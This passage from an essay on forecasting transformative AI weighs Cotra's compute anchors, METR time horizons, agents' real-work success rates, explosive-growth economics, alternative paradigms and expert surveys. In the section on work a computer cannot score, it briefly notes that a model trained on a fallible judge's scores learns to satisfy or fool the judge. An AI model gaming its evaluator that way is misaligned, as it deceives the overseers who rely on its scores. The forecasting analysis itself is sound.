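The million is only an illustration. Cotra's formula gives far more, about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ pieces of feedback for the brain-sized network behind three of her anchors. She counted subjective time, which a computer can simulate faster than real time; collecting that much feedback would be infeasible if each piece took a year in the real world. Her long-horizon anchor also assumes that nearly all the learning comes from feedback on long tasks. Present models learn a great deal from text before they attempt any long task, so they should need far fewer long attempts.

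Adding parallel attempts helps only up to a point, because a model has to learn from one round before its next attempts can improve. If it needs 100 successive rounds and each attempt takes a month, the rounds will take more than eight years even with unlimited chips, and the right-hand column of the table can't be achieved.

The essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* makes an argument of this kind. It holds that transformative AGI by 2043 depends on training methods that don't require learning one step after another the way people do, and gives a 40% chance that researchers will find them. A commenter replied that a machine that learned the way people do would be enough, because a person can learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years. That reply is good if researchers can build such an efficient learner, which Cotra doubted they could design by hand. A company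 would then need to train it for ten years only once and could copy the result.

How long an attempt lasts also depends little on how long the job would take a person. A model may finish a month of human programming in hours, and the tests for the program may run in seconds. A drug trial or a growing season lasts just as long when an AI is in charge. The table therefore matters most for work in which the physical world or other people have to respond, and much less for software, mathematics and anything that researchers can simulate well.

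An eight-year training programme can produce transformative AI by 2036 only if it starts by 2028 and succeeds on the first attempt. With until 2100, a laboratory could run eight such programmes in a row and learn from each failure.

### Work that a computer cannot score

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. The recent acceleration that Epoch AI found fits this pattern, since all three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check work may not have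 sped up.

METR has tested models on work that calls for judgment. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the designs of newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR told reporters that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish, so nobody can yet extrapolate them as people do for coding.

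People can score work that software can't. If specialists paid $100 an hour spent an hour judging each of a million attempts, the bill would be $100 million, much less than the price of a leading data centre. Hiring enough good judges would be harder than paying them, and a more serious problem is that judges make mistakes. A model trained on a fallible judge's scores learns to satisfy the judge, which can differ from producing a good research plan or business strategy.

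Ordinary use may supply some of the missing feedback. Karnofsky expected one industry after another to adopt narrow AI systems. He thought each system would produce data on how people use AI and draw attention to whatever still blocks wider use. For example, a system that writes a company's sales plans for five years leaves a record of which plans worked. Such feedback is slow and noisy, and it supports long-range forecasts more than near-term ones, but nobody has to design a simulation of commerce to get it.

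### What the time horizons measure

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that models can handle long tasks. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, which is based on how long skilled people take to do software and research tasks. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

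*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, reported that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without more total compute, but one that already uses half cannot. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, though the reasoning still looks sound.

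Several analysts have checked these numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, some of which METR had to guess because no tester finished the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the present pace, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so such an error would hardly change estimates of when TAI will arrive. A bias that grew with the length of the task would matter more. The measured trend would be wrong, for example, if METR's best testers did the hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

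Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them half an hour are almost equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, which makes some of the earlier growth less impressive than the chart suggests. This flat stretch does not explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed it by then.

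The longest tasks are also the least common. METR estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January she had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original prediction, although the tasks have changed.

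Better measurements of AI capabilities will be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. The same design would take 200,000 hours for year-long tasks. Forecasters will therefore have to rely more on how AI performs in ordinary jobs.

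### How AI does in ordinary jobs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

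A success rate of about half on tasks of two to four hours implies a time horizon roughly a tenth of the one METR measured for the best public models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a wider gap at 80% success. Naam converted a general index of capabilities into time horizons, which were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

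The 80% standard probably exaggerates the gap. If more than a fifth of the jobs that staff assign are impossible as stated, or depend on something the agent can't access, then no agent can reach 80% on tasks of any length. But other evidence also shows that models do worse in real jobs than in tests. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

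Naam also argues that real-world performance is improving much more slowly than the charts imply. The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap, because if both horizons grow tenfold a year, a tenfold gap puts real-world performance only a year behind. To illustrate the effect of slower growth, we can calculate when a real-work horizon that starts at three hours in October 2026 would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work.

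| Doubling time of the real-work horizon | Year-long jobs done half the time |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2029 |
| 1 year | 2036 |
| 2 years | 2045 |
| 5 years | 2073 |

A model that finished year-long jobs half the time would not necessarily be transformative, and no one knows whether growth would stay exponential for nine more doublings. Still, the table shows why Naam's criticism, if correct, should lower a forecast for the 2030s a great deal but one for 2100 only a little. Models could reach year-long jobs decades before 2100 even if progress were more than fifteen times slower than METR's trend.

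Forecasters seem to agree that AI's performance on long, open-ended work is the thing to watch. In METR's 2025 survey, eight AI forecasters and ten superforecasters initially put the chance of a threefold speed-up by 2029 at 20% and 8% respectively, and also said what would change their forecasts. When they supposed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, their forecasts rose to 20.5% and 18%, which closed most of the gap between the groups. Supposing that AI could beat humans at day-long engineering tasks changed their forecasts little. One participant objected that such tasks fail to capture novelty and open-ended planning.

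### From capability to economic growth

Under a capability definition, the subtraction ends there. A growth definition also requires the economy to respond, and economists disagree about whether even very capable AI would make world output grow ten times faster.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that AI could cause explosive growth, defined as at least 30% a year. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again, so growth sped up. The loop broke when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI that could replace human workers would restore it, because a richer economy could build more AI workers, which would have more ideas and produce more output.

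Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the debate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They added that the AI workforce could expand very quickly, and that automating many jobs within a few years would by itself raise output sharply. After assessing nine counterarguments and finding most unlikely to be decisive, they concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Their open questions include how strictly governments will regulate AI, how much physical production will limit growth, and how fast automation can happen.

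| Issue | Why growth could explode | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Companies can copy a trained model onto every available chip | Chips, power plants and factories take years to build |
| Ideas | Many more minds would work on research | Ideas get harder to find, and experiments take time |
| Tasks AI can't do | People can move into them | Output can't outrun the slowest essential task |
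| Regulation | Countries that allow automation gain a large advantage | Licensing, liability and job protection can keep people in the loop |
| History | Growth has sped up before, most recently in the Industrial Revolution | Growth in the richest countries has been steady for well over a century |

The argument about tasks AI can't do is often overstated. If producing anything takes many kinds of work in fixed proportions, and AI does a share *a* of today's human work at negligible cost, people move into the remaining work. Output can then rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*) before people's time limits it again.

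| Share of work that AI does | Largest rise in output | How long growth of 32% a year could last |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 2.5 years |
| 90% | 10× | 8 years |
| 99% | 100× | 17 years |

So even if people had to keep doing a tenth of all work forever, the economy could still grow for eight years at the 32% a year that Cotra's definition requires. Whether it did would depend on how quickly AI took over the other 90%. If that happened gradually over 30 years, it would add only about 8% a year, which would be extraordinary by modern standards but far below 32%.

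The calculation is crude and could overstate or understate the limit. Consumers can switch to whatever AI has made cheap, which loosens the limit. But an accountant can't become a nurse overnight, and ten times the output takes far more machines, minerals and energy. Physical work is especially important because LEAP's definition of AGI leaves it out entirely. An AI that met that definition might design a power station in an afternoon, but people would still have to pour the concrete until robots could do it.

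The METR survey shows that informed people disagree widely on this step. It covered extreme events, including a year in which the world's energy consumption doubled. The AI forecasters gave every such event a median probability above 18%, while the superforecasters gave every one less than 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they supposed that AI progress became three or even ten times faster, but their answers did not converge. The superforecasters pointed to technical and physical barriers and to human intervention. The survey had 18 participants, so it is better evidence of what people disagree about than of what will happen.

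LEAP's panel, which includes economists, takes a middle position. In spring 2026 its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts gave, on average, a 35% chance of a 9 or a 10, which leaves a 65% chance of an impact no greater than electricity's. Electricity changed nearly every industry without making the world economy grow by 30% a year. Most tournament forecasts of economic growth are cautious too. But 2040 leaves little time for the slow steps, so a forecaster who expects a modest effect by then can still expect a transformative one by 2100.

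### Delays and blocks

For each bottleneck, a forecaster should ask whether it would delay TAI or block it. The next table again uses a hazard rate of 2% a year from the end of 2026, with a 50% chance that a particular bottleneck exists.

| The bottleneck, if it exists | TAI by 2036 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no effect | 18% | 78% |
| Delays TAI by ten years | 9% | 75% |
| Blocks TAI until after 2100 | 9% | 39% |

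The delay and the block have the same effect on the forecast for 2036, but for 2100 the delay removes three percentage points and the block removes half of the total. A good argument for a low probability in the 2030s is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect a low probability by 2100.

The shortage of human text will cause a delay at worst, since companies have already begun to train on other things. Slow feedback is also mostly a delay, because laboratories can wait for month-long attempts if they can't avoid them. It is harder to tell whether work that nobody can score reliably will cause a delay or a permanent limit. Models have improved at it over the past year, which suggests a delay, but they could level off well short of the best people if they can only be trained with a judge they can fool. A task that gradient descent could not learn at any scale would permanently block present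 methods, but not necessarily TAI, because people learn these tasks, so at least one way of learning them exists.

Forecasters can easily subtract for the same problem twice. Cotra's 10% reserve already includes the possibility that gradient descent can't find a transformative model at any scale. Someone who thinks the reserve should be 20% because some tasks look unlearnable should lower her 78% to 0.78 × 0.8/0.9, or 69%. Multiplying 78% by 0.8 gives 62%, which is too low because it subtracts the original reserve twice.

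Delays can overlap as well. If chips and environments are both ten years late and companies work on them at the same time, TAI is ten years late, not twenty. But slow adoption starts mostly after the AI exists, so a ten-year lag in adoption adds to a ten-year delay in capability. Under a growth definition, the two delays together would cut the 78% in the table's first row to 66% and the probability for 2036 to zero.

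Regulation and physical limits could also hold growth below the threshold permanently. To account for this, the forecaster should multiply the probability of AGI by the probability that AGI would lead to the required growth. Someone who gives AGI a 75% chance by 2100, and a two-thirds chance of leading to tenfold growth within the century, has a 50% forecast for TAI on the strict reading. The deduction should be smaller on the broad reading, because AI that changed work, science and government as much as steam and factories did would count as transformative even if the economy never grew by more than 10% a year.

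## Adding other routes to transformative AI, and why they matter more by 2100

Cotra thought her model's probabilities were too high for the near term and too low for late in the century, by which time researchers would probably have found an entirely different path to TAI. The model includes only one path, training a single enormous neural network. Other paths add little to the probability of TAI by 2035 because researchers have only nine years to find one and make it work, compared with 74 years by 2100.

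### The soft upper bound argument

Cotra's forecast can serve as a soft upper bound on TAI's arrival date because TAI arrives when the first route succeeds. Routes cheaper than the one she described can make TAI arrive earlier but not later.

If the expensive route succeeds by a given year with probability *P*, and the other routes independently succeed with probability *Q*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

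*P* + (1 − *P*)*Q*.

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 20%, the total is 60%, of which the other routes contribute ten percentage points. If *P* is 90% and *Q* is unchanged, they contribute only two, so they matter most to forecasters who doubt the expensive route.

Taken literally, the argument implies that Cotra's probabilities are underestimates, and some of her technical advisers read them that way. She treated them as central estimates because she also saw reasons to lower them, including the burden of proof on such a startling claim.

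The argument assumes that the compute-heavy route would work with roughly the estimated amount of computation. The main support is that evolution produced general intelligence by blind search, and researchers should be able to use computation at least as intelligently. Some defenders of the bound also argue that someone who knew only that 10²⁹ FLOP was too little and 10⁴¹ was enough could treat each of the 12 orders of magnitude in between as equally likely to be the one that suffices, which gives each about 8%. But the 10⁴¹ figure comes from animal evolution, and neural networks could stop improving long before using that much. The only route with a proven record would then be a simulation of evolution itself, and nobody knows how to set up the environment for one.

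A second assumption, that someone will take the route once they can pay for it, is less secure than it sounds. A training run at Cotra's spending limit would cost about $2.2 trillion in 2100, and nobody would spend that without good evidence from smaller runs that it would work. A ban or a lack of training environments could also prevent a run that someone could afford.

Finally, the routes must not hinder one another. This is the safest assumption, though it has exceptions. Success with language models draws researchers away from the other routes, and a frightening accident on one route could lead governments to restrict them all.

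### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Cotra's expensive route might not work at all. He also argued that the first AGI will use a design to which her estimates of parameters and training don't apply.

Yudkowsky argued that although a human brain runs on about 20 watts, nobody forecasts AGI by asking when computers will have 20 watts available, because machines use energy so differently from brains. He expected them to use computation just as differently. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the amount of hardware available.

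He also mostly suspected that if someone enlarged the exact design of GPT-3 to the size Cotra considered human-like, it would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent objects halfway through this argument that if the expensive route may not work, Cotra's forecast is neither an upper bound nor predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that" and separates two claims. The first is that biological estimates provide very little information about when AGI will arrive. The second, which comes from his own view of the field, is that Cotra's dates are too late. A forecaster who accepts only the first claim has no reason to expect AGI sooner, but loses Cotra's main support for a high probability by 2100 and has to fall back on something like Davidson's base rate.

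Karnofsky replied that Cotra's argument had never depended on TAI coming from present methods. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build TAI by blind trial and error on long tasks. He didn't think the exact GPT design would be enough, but he considered something fairly close to it a strong contender, given decades to improve the design and build environments. He also saw no good reason to be confident that a new approach would have taken over by 2040. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade. Approaches had changed more often before 2012, but probably because they were making less progress.

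The two also disagreed about how much to learn from earlier forecasts. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years away, which fits Cotra's 2020 median of about 2050. Karnofsky responded with the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI for 2010 to 2020. Karnofsky thought that even if TAI comes decades after that, Moravec did better than the many people who considered AI too remote to think about.

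### What 2020 to 2026 showed

Scott Alexander finds in his Astral Codex Ten review that no new paradigm has appeared since Cotra wrote. The one visible break is a jump in time horizons around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and he doesn't think that was the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted.

Models have also gone far beyond GPT-4, so Yudkowsky's guess about a plateau looks wrong. Strictly speaking, nobody has tested it, because companies changed the models' design as they made them larger. One change was the mixture of experts, in which only some parts of a network process each input. In 2021, Yudkowsky had used it as his example of a modest improvement and didn't expect it to lead to much. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a study written mostly at Google DeepMind, credit it with making trillion-parameter models manageable to run.

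He was right that even a small shift would upset Cotra's calculations if it halved costs in less than two years. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Epoch AI's figure implies, costs halve in less than eight months.

Alexander credits Yudkowsky for arguing that either deep learning would lead to transformative AI quickly, or, if it needed until the 2050s, researchers would find something better first. Both possibilities put transformative AI before 2050, and Alexander thinks the first is coming true. The six years since 2020 are evidence about only that first possibility. While bigger models kept getting better, few companies had a reason to look hard for anything else, so the absence of a new paradigm is weak evidence of how quickly one would appear if progress stopped.

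### Do most researchers expect present methods to fail?

The best-known evidence that AI will need another route is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published with a panel report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025). The survey had 475 participants, 67% of them academics. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The panel also named gaps in current systems, such as long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events.

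This finding is weaker evidence for other routes than it first appears, because the question gave no date and covered only scaling, not other ways of developing present methods. A researcher who expects a company to add continual learning to a language model in 2029 and reach AGI in 2031 could honestly have answered "very unlikely".

Definitions of the status quo differ in the same way. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) counts a technique as current only if it is already known and involves no "qualitatively new ideas". Under that definition, a neural network that kept learning while in use might be a new method. It would still be closely based on today's networks, so it belongs with present methods when a forecaster estimates the chance of other routes.

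Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. They report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods won't reach human-level AGI without additions. But they class most of the missing pieces, including longer memory, continual learning and better decisions in interactive settings, as evolutions, and large research groups are already working on them. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising it.

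Over 60% of the AAAI respondents wanted future systems to include a symbolic component. Symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, dominated the field's early decades. Jones, in *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence*, describes combining it with neural networks as one of the hottest trends in AI. This combination already partly exists, since a language model that submits its proofs to a proof checker is using a symbolic program. But the respondents may have wanted logic built into the model itself, rather than available to it as an external tool.

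Since the survey, present methods have gone further than many of its respondents probably expected. The time horizon of the best models has grown from about an hour to as much as 27 hours. Genewein and colleagues list recent results that include a proof that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, and the translation of 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in less than two weeks. A computer can check the answers in both kinds of work. These results should make a forecaster less confident that present methods will fail, but the panel's doubts about continual learning and the physical world remain.

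### The candidates

The best-funded alternative is the world model, a system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to build such systems at a company called AMI. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports LeCun's view that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. His preferred method predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts AMI's funding at $1.03 billion and reports that research from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the method's goal but showed that current models remain brittle.

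Others have made the same move. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who began to feel he was hitting a dead end after more than seven years of studying language models.

One argument for world models is that language models learn descriptions of the world without experiencing it. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) cites a 2024 study that trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model produced sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, which suggests that it had no usable map of the city. However, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told 蒋's source that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

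World models are only partly a separate route to transformative AI, because most of them are themselves neural networks that learn by gradient descent. If present methods fail because they learn from the wrong data, world models could succeed, but they would probably fail too if gradient descent can't find a transformative model at any scale.

Brain-inspired designs would depart further from present methods. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that predicting the next word may not capture processes such as intuition, and favours systems that combine planning, reasoning and memory with interaction. Genewein and colleagues mention networks of spiking neurons, which signal in brief pulses as brain cells do, but only when speculating about what a paradigm shift might bring. Karnofsky thought a breakthrough from neuroscience could produce AI with nearly all the brain's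 abilities without enormous training runs, but he had no particular reason to expect such a breakthrough within 15 years.

In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer, instead of copying the brain's general principles. This route needs the least understanding of intelligence and the most measurement. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A map of connections also leaves out much of how each cell behaves. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986, but decades later nobody had simulated the worm's behavior fully. Genewein and colleagues include uploading human brains among the feats that even a superintelligence might not manage. Emulation therefore adds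 almost nothing to the probability of transformative AI by 2035 and a small amount to the probability by 2100.

New hardware is mainly a way to make other routes cheaper. Candidates include analog computing, which calculates with continuous physical quantities, and neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's circuits. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, as Cotra's estimate implies, each operation takes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. An operation in OpenAI's data centres takes some 50 times more energy, so a large improvement is physically possible. But cheaper computation would help companies that train ordinary neural networks at least as much as it would help their rivals.

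TAI could also come from many specialised systems, none of them transformative alone. Karnofsky considered this more likely than a single "master run", and expected narrow systems to take on broader work until together they automated enough of science to be transformative. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems of cooperating AI agents, argues that such systems offer a way past the diminishing returns from enlarging one model. Genewein and colleagues compare such groups to research institutes, which solve problems that no single scientist could. But human groups benefit from having members with different skills, and it is an open question how much near-identical language models gain from working together.

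The agents in these proposals are mostly language models. A group of them could succeed even if the attempt to build one all-purpose model failed, so this route could still lead to transformative AI if Cotra's picture of a single training run is wrong. That is less likely if there is some essential kind of work that no model built with present methods can do.

### How the rate affects 2035 and 2100

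To see what other routes contribute, suppose that present methods never lead to TAI and that other routes produce it at a constant hazard rate, starting at the end of 2026.

| Chance each year | TAI by 2035 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 31% |
| 1% | 9% | 52% |
| 3% | 24% | 90% |

Depending on the rate chosen, the 2035 figure varies by 20 percentage points and the 2100 figure by almost 60. When the rate is near 1%, raising it by 0.1 percentage points adds 0.8 points to the 2035 figure and 3.4 to the 2100 figure.

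These figures assume that present methods fail. If there is a 50% chance of that, other routes add 2 to 12 percentage points to the total for 2035 and 15 to 45 points to the total for 2100. A forecaster for 2035 can therefore concentrate on whether present methods will work in time, while a forecaster for 2100 also has to estimate what happens if they never work. There is very little evidence on that question, because growth in compute, algorithmic progress and time horizons all measure present methods. The rate for other routes has the weakest evidence of any input, which makes the 2100 estimate less reliable.

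Someone who can't choose among the three rates should average the probabilities, not the rates. Equal weights on the table's rows give 12% by 2035 and 58% by 2100. Using the average rate, a constant 1.5%, would give 13% and 67%. The 2100 figure is then too high because a single average rate leaves out the possibility that the true rate is very low.

### What could inform the rate

Past changes of paradigm offer one clue, and Yudkowsky counts two. AI researchers moved from programs that searched through possible moves, as in chess, to statistical methods that learned from large amounts of data, and then to huge neural networks with a long, separate training phase. The statistical period was quite unlike the present one. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, combined 107 models because nobody had a standard way to turn more computing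 power into better results.

There have been two paradigm changes in the 70 years since 1956, or about 3% a year. Most new paradigms won't be enough for TAI, so we need to reduce this rate further. If one in three would be enough, the rate is about 1% a year, and if one in six would be, it is about 0.5%. The 3% row in the table applies only if every new paradigm would be enough.

Two paradigm changes in 70 years are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If such changes occur at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 10% a year. Historians could also count the changes differently, since neural networks existed throughout the period but became dominant only late in it.

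Davidson's base rate gives lower numbers. After 70 years of failure, his central first-trial probability implies a 1/370 (0.27%) chance of success in the next year, and his optimistic one implies 0.59%. Counting researchers instead of years raises the central figure to about 0.5%, if the field has kept growing at 11% a year. So an annual chance of 0.5% doesn't require especially optimistic assumptions, but anyone who prefers 1% or more should have reasons to think the coming decades will be more productive than the past seven.

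One such reason is that other routes could attract much more effort. AMI's $1.03 billion is about 2% of what OpenAI alone expected to spend on compute in 2026. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to pursue new paradigms more intensely if scaling reaches a ceiling. Many of the chips and data centres would still be there, so researchers with a promising idea would not have to wait for hardware the way neural network researchers did.

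AI could also help. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that pace, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Even if models never improved beyond their 2026 level, researchers could use vastly more of them to write code, run experiments and check proofs. The benefit would be smaller if progress is limited mainly by the difficulty of finding good research directions, since present models are weakest at that kind of work.

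### Why the rate may not be constant

A good idea also takes time to mature. Yudkowsky dates the start of the deep learning revolution to 2006, when Hinton and Salakhutdinov published a way to train networks with several layers. GPT-3 followed 14 years later, and two decades of work have still not produced TAI. A new approach would probably develop faster because it would start with far better computers, but under most plausible delays it still would not be ready by 2035.

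The next table shows how the result changes with different paths for the yearly rate. In the second row, a new approach takes 20 years to mature. In the third, money and talent move to other routes after current methods disappoint. In the fourth, AI research declines from mid-century.

| Chance each year | TAI by 2035 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 9% | 52% |
| None until the end of 2046, then 1% | 0% | 42% |
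| 0.5% until the end of 2035, then 2% | 4% | 74% |
| 1% until the end of 2050, then 0.2% | 9% | 29% |

The third and fourth rows both start from ordinary-looking assumptions, but their results differ by 45 points. Which is more realistic depends on how investors and governments would respond to a failure. AI has gone through several "winters", which AAAI attributes to over-promising. A collapse after trillions of dollars of investment could discredit the field for a generation. But the models of 2026 are already useful, so companies that sold them would still earn money and have reason to look for something better. A long decline in research therefore seems less likely than in the 1970s, though it could follow if chips stopped getting cheaper.

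### What a failure of present methods would reveal

The formula for combining routes assumed that they succeed or fail independently, but they probably don't. If decades of work and enormous training runs failed to produce TAI, one explanation would be that TAI is harder than people thought, which would lower every other route's chance of success too.

Suppose a forecaster thinks TAI is equally likely to be moderately hard or very hard to build. If it is moderately hard, present methods have a 30% chance of failing, and other routes have a 3% chance of arriving each year. If it is very hard, those figures are 90% and 0.5%. Before learning whether present methods will work, the forecaster should give other routes a 60% chance of success by 2100. Learning that present methods will never suffice raises the probability that TAI is very hard from 50% to 75% (0.9/(0.9 + 0.3)), which lowers the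 chance for other routes to 46%.

A forecaster who multiplies the chance that present methods fail by an optimistic success rate for other routes will overestimate the total probability by 2100. The success rate has to apply to worlds where present methods have failed, and transformative AI is, on average, harder to build in those worlds.

How far to lower it depends on the reason for the failure.

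| Why present methods fell short | Effect on other routes |
|---|---|
| They need far more feedback than anyone can collect | Small, since people learn from much less |
| Nobody can reliably score the most important work | Large for any system that learns from scores, small for brain emulation |
| Chips stopped getting cheaper | Large, except for new hardware and much more efficient designs |
| Governments stopped AI research | As large as the effect on present methods |
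| AI became capable but the economy barely responded | Large under a growth definition, whichever route produced the AI |

The human brain learns with little feedback and does work that nobody can score exactly, which limits how pessimistic a forecaster can be on the basis of the first two rows. But the brain's existence is no evidence about how soon researchers could build a machine that does the same. It is as compatible with a rate of 0.2% a year as with one of 3%.

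## Checking the estimate against surveys and forecasting tournaments

Respondents in surveys and forecasting tournaments give probabilities directly. They can weigh anything they think relevant, including the wars, treaties and new ideas that models leave out, but readers rarely learn how they weighed these factors. Their forecasts give mixed results as an outside check. Most groups give 70% to 85% by 2100 when asked what AI will be able to do, which is close to what compute projections support and far above Davidson's 20%. But some of the same people give less than 3% when asked about economic growth.

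### Near and far estimates side by side

The largest surveys cover researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. It drew responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those reached. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than a capability definition of TAI. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so their answers leave out the possibility of long wars and bans.

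The first round took place in 2016. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky read its results as giving about a 20% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. His own forecasts for TAI were similar.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters spent four months exchanging arguments and revising their answers. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given date that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered it, and only five of the experts specialised in AI.

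In LEAP's spring 2026 forecast, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median date was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%). The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts the panel's even-odds date in the late 2050s rather than 2050.

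Epoch AI's 2023 review of timeline forecasts also included Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests. Samotsvety forecast the arrival of an AI that passes a hard version of the Turing test against a very capable person who can consult experts.

Several prominent forecasts from November 2026 cover only the near term. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, provisionally gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege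 Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

| Forecast | Event | Respondents | Near figure | Middle figure | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 259 | 20% by 2036 | 50% by 2060 | 70% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Same | 461 | 12% by 2030 | 40% by 2050 | 74% |
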